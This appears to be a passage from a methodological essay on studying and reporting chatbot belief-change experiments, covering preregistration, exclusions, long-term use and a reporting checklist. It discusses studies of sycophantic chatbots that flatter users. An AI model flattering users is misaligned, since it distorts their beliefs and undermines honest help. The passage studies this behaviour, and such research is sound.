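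*Preregistration* means publishing the hypotheses, outcomes, exclusions and analysis before seeing the data. Readers can then check whether a researcher chose the main outcome because it gave the desired result. A prediction of "no difference" should include a margin, the largest difference that would still count as none. Batista and Griffiths preregistered that the chatbot with fitted examples would raise confidence by a "similar or greater" amount compared with the unmodified one. They gave no margin, so only a clearly smaller rise could have contradicted the prediction.

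Departures from a plan are often reasonable if researchers disclose them. Batista and Griffiths had planned to exclude incomplete cases but instead recovered partial data to reduce the differences in dropout. They also changed the statistical test and the language model that marked the answers. The change to the exclusions matters most because it affects who is in the analysis. Reporting the result with and without the partial data would show whether that change affected it.

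### From one chat to months of use

A short experiment can show that a conversation changes beliefs right afterwards, but multiplying that effect by a hundred would not reliably estimate the effect of a hundred chats. People may get used to flattery, forget what they heard, or hear the same argument again. Study conditions also differ from ordinary use. Participants in the number puzzle received $1.10 for a study that took a median of 5.4 minutes, and Conlon and Schwardmann paid a bonus to people whose conversations were more engaged and on-topic. Ordinary users choose their own subjects, stop when they like, and may return to a chatbot that remembers them.

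*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports an experiment on repeated use, which randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal topics with it every other day for three weeks. Their certainty after each session stayed flat or fell slightly, and the sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly. This counts against a simple build-up of certainty from chat to chat. But participants chose among 16 topics and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier sessions, so the experiment didn't test what happens when someone returns to the same belief for weeks.

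Another problem is that participants partly choose how much they use the chatbot. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week randomized experiment by Fang and colleagues in which the assigned conditions had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent. Comparing heavy and light users doesn't show that use was the cause, so a study of beliefs over several months should compare the randomly assigned groups.

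### Numbers to report

A report of a chatbot experiment should give:

- the number of people assigned, finishing and analysed in each group, with reasons for exclusions
- the exact model versions and instructions, and the length of the chats
- ratings of each chatbot's behaviour, and the number of arguments for and against the user's view, in full conversations and in replies to fixed messages
- averages and standard deviations before and after the chat in each group, on the original scale, with the share of people at each end of the scale
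- the correlation between pretest and posttest, and the time between them
- the difference between groups on the primary outcome, with its 95% confidence interval
- accuracy, average confidence and Brier score, where questions have known answers
- revision after contrary evidence in each group, in log-odds, where the study claims entrenchment
- the margin and 90% confidence interval behind any claim of "no effect"
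- the result under extreme bounds for missing people
- the number of outcomes and comparisons tested, and every departure from the preregistered plan.
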